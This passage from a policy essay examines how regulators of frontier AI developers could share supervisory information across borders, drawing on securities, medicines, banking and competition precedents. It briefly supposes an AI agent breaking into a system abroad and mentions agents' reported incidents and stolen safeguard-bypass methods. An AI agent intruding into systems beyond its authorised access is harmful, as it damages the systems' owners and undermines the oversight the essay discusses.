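Regulators may want information about a developer before anything goes wrong. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* describes supervision as powers to gather information combined with wide discretion in using them. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* argues that supervision would let a government build expertise and detect problems early before imposing rigid rules. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*.

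AI regulators could cover supervision in an annex with its own rules, much as Asia-Pacific securities regulators have a separate memorandum for supervision. Each home authority might share a quarterly summary of a developer's tests and internal use of its models. Recipients could use the summaries to decide what to ask next, but would need to make a separate request before using the information in a case. California already collects quarterly summaries of this kind, so an annex would need to add a legal gateway for sharing them but wouldn't need to add a new report.

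### If nearly all the requests go to one country

Belfield expects international oversight to concentrate on five to ten very large companies. Most of the leading ones are American, so American authorities would do much of the work and might get little in return. In its 2004 fiscal year, by contrast, the SEC made almost as many requests to foreign securities regulators as it answered.

But a developer's home regulator may need foreign evidence too. If an agent breaks into a system abroad, the system's owner has logs that the developer lacks, and these may contradict the developer's account. An American investigator might want records from many of the organisations that OpenAI notified about its agents' incidents, and could get them more easily if those organisations' governments expected help from the United States in return.

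The flow would still be uneven, but regulators could reduce the burden by combining their requests. If a model caused the same fault in ten countries, one regulator could write on behalf of all ten. The agreement could also let the authority receiving a request recover unusual costs, as British financial regulators can.

### Whether regulators could keep the secrets

A leaked test could make an attack easier, whereas a leaked bank statement may embarrass a client or help a competitor. Thurnherr adds that test results could point rivals or attackers to lines of research they would otherwise have ignored.

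Medicines regulators have dealt with part of this problem. A factory inspection report can reveal how a company makes a drug, and American law long prevented the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from giving such trade secrets to foreign regulators without the owner's consent. In 2012 Congress allowed the FDA to share trade secrets from drug inspections with governments it had certified as having both the legal authority and a "demonstrated ability" to protect them.

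In August 2017 the FDA, the European Commission and the European Medicines Agency signed a new confidentiality commitment that let the FDA send complete inspection reports to European regulators. Under a related agreement, the FDA also assessed each EU member state's inspectorate separately. It finished in July 2019, and each side could then usually rely on the other's inspections instead of inspecting the same factory itself.

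The precedent shows that a legislature can let an agency share trade secrets without the company's consent and still limit who receives them, and that the checks take years, even between close trading partners.

The medicines precedent is less reassuring about leaks. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems, and some of the stolen documents about Covid-19 vaccines later appeared online. Regulators went on sharing information. But a thief still needs a factory to make a vaccine from a stolen document, and may be able to use a stolen method of bypassing a model's safeguards the same day. AI regulators could follow the medicines precedent for incident logs and ordinary test results, but it does not justify sharing model weights or detailed attack methods.

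### If Washington stays out

The federal government could decline to join even a well-drafted agreement, just as it did not sign the Paris Call. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start and admit others later.

The European Commission, Australia and South Korea could exchange alerts and anything American developers had filed with them. A foreign consumer agency could still ask the FTC for help under the FTC's own statute, which does not require the FTC to join a multilateral agreement first. The members would also have rules ready if Congress later created an AI regulator.

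Without the United States, the other regulators would mostly exchange second-hand information. They could compare what a developer had told each of them and find contradictions, but they would still struggle to check its account against the original logs. The agreement would then be useful for warnings but much less so for investigations.

### If developers become less open

A developer may tell an institute less if the institute belongs to a network that includes regulators. The Frontier Model Forum warns that fear of penalties or lawsuits discourages sharing. It also reports that exchanges among its members have improved safety, but it offers no independent measure of this.

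Pistillo and Stix suggest separating the officials who receive technical information from those who enforce the rules. Strict secrecy rules already require European financial regulators to share some information only in summaries that do not identify a company. Governments could also reward candour, as the EU does when it waives the fine for the first company to provide enough evidence of a cartel.

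An AI agreement could provide for every signatory to lower the penalty for a developer that promptly reported an incident. The reduction should not apply if the developer had concealed the incident or ignored earlier warnings. Some developers would still tell institutes less than they do now. Regulators might accept that loss of information if they gained the power to obtain logs from companies that had never been forthcoming.

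### Company waivers and joint supervisory groups

At a 2025 panel of AI regulators, one speaker recommended learning from cooperation on competition and data protection, according to IAPP's *How three AI regulators view cross border regulation* (2025). Competition authorities often rely on waivers. A company planning a large merger may need approval in several countries, and confidentiality law may stop the authorities from discussing its documents with each other. The company can waive that protection and usually has good reason to, because conflicting decisions could delay or ruin the deal.

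A waiver would let CAISSI or the British institute share a developer's test results without waiting for a new statute. OpenAI might have signed one after the Medicare breach to show that its account was accurate. But frontier developers rarely need a government's approval to release a model, so they have less reason to agree than merging companies do. Regulators could attach a standard waiver to their agreement for willing developers, but would need compulsory powers to get results from the rest.

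Banking supervisors form joint groups, called colleges, for individual international banks. The bank's home supervisor normally leads the group, and supervisors from other countries contribute what they know. AI regulators could form a college for each large developer, agree on one set of questions and compare the answers. According to A-Team Insight, IOSCO has also suggested cross-border groups for difficult problems, while acknowledging the legal obstacles to sharing information.

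A supervisory college, a group of regulators from the countries where a firm operates, needs a capable supervisor from the firm's home country. Regulators formed a college in the late 1980s for the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), whose structure left no single authority overseeing the whole group. They did not close the bank until July 1991, after years of fraud. In 1992 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banking supervisors, said that a capable home authority should supervise every international bank as a whole, and that host countries could restrict the operations of a bank that lacked such supervision. A college for OpenAI or Anthropic would have the same weakness as BCCI's until the United States had an AI supervisor.

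### A treaty or pressure through market access

A treaty could oblige governments to give their regulators the missing powers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several proposals, including a framework convention and a multinational research consortium, and recommends a conditional safety treaty. Under Belfield's proposal, an international agency would certify national regulation, and only certified countries could import advanced chips. This would give governments a strong reason to take part, although he acknowledges that the comparable regime for nuclear energy took decades to build.

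The great powers also agree less about AI than they did about nuclear weapons or aviation. Trager and colleagues warn that some governments might use international monitoring to study their rivals' most advanced companies. In July 2026 the United Nations brought all 193 member states together to discuss AI governance, but the two leading AI powers remain far from a common position (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). A treaty limited to a few allies would be easier to conclude, but their legislatures might still have to pass the same assistance powers and gateways that a memorandum would require.

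A regulator in a country with a large market can instead demand records directly from developers and make market access depend on receiving them, much as the United States did with Chinese companies' stock listings. But small countries have less leverage, and developers could face dozens of overlapping demands.

Making waivers a condition of market access could also make them more useful. A group of countries could require any developer that sells models there to consent in advance to its home authorities sharing incident records with the group's regulators. That would remove one obstacle to CAISSI passing on a report, but CAISSI could still lack the records or refuse to share them. The group would also have to exclude developers that refused to consent. The American audit regulator did not do this with Chinese accounting firms, which it registered even though they had withheld a similar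 consent.
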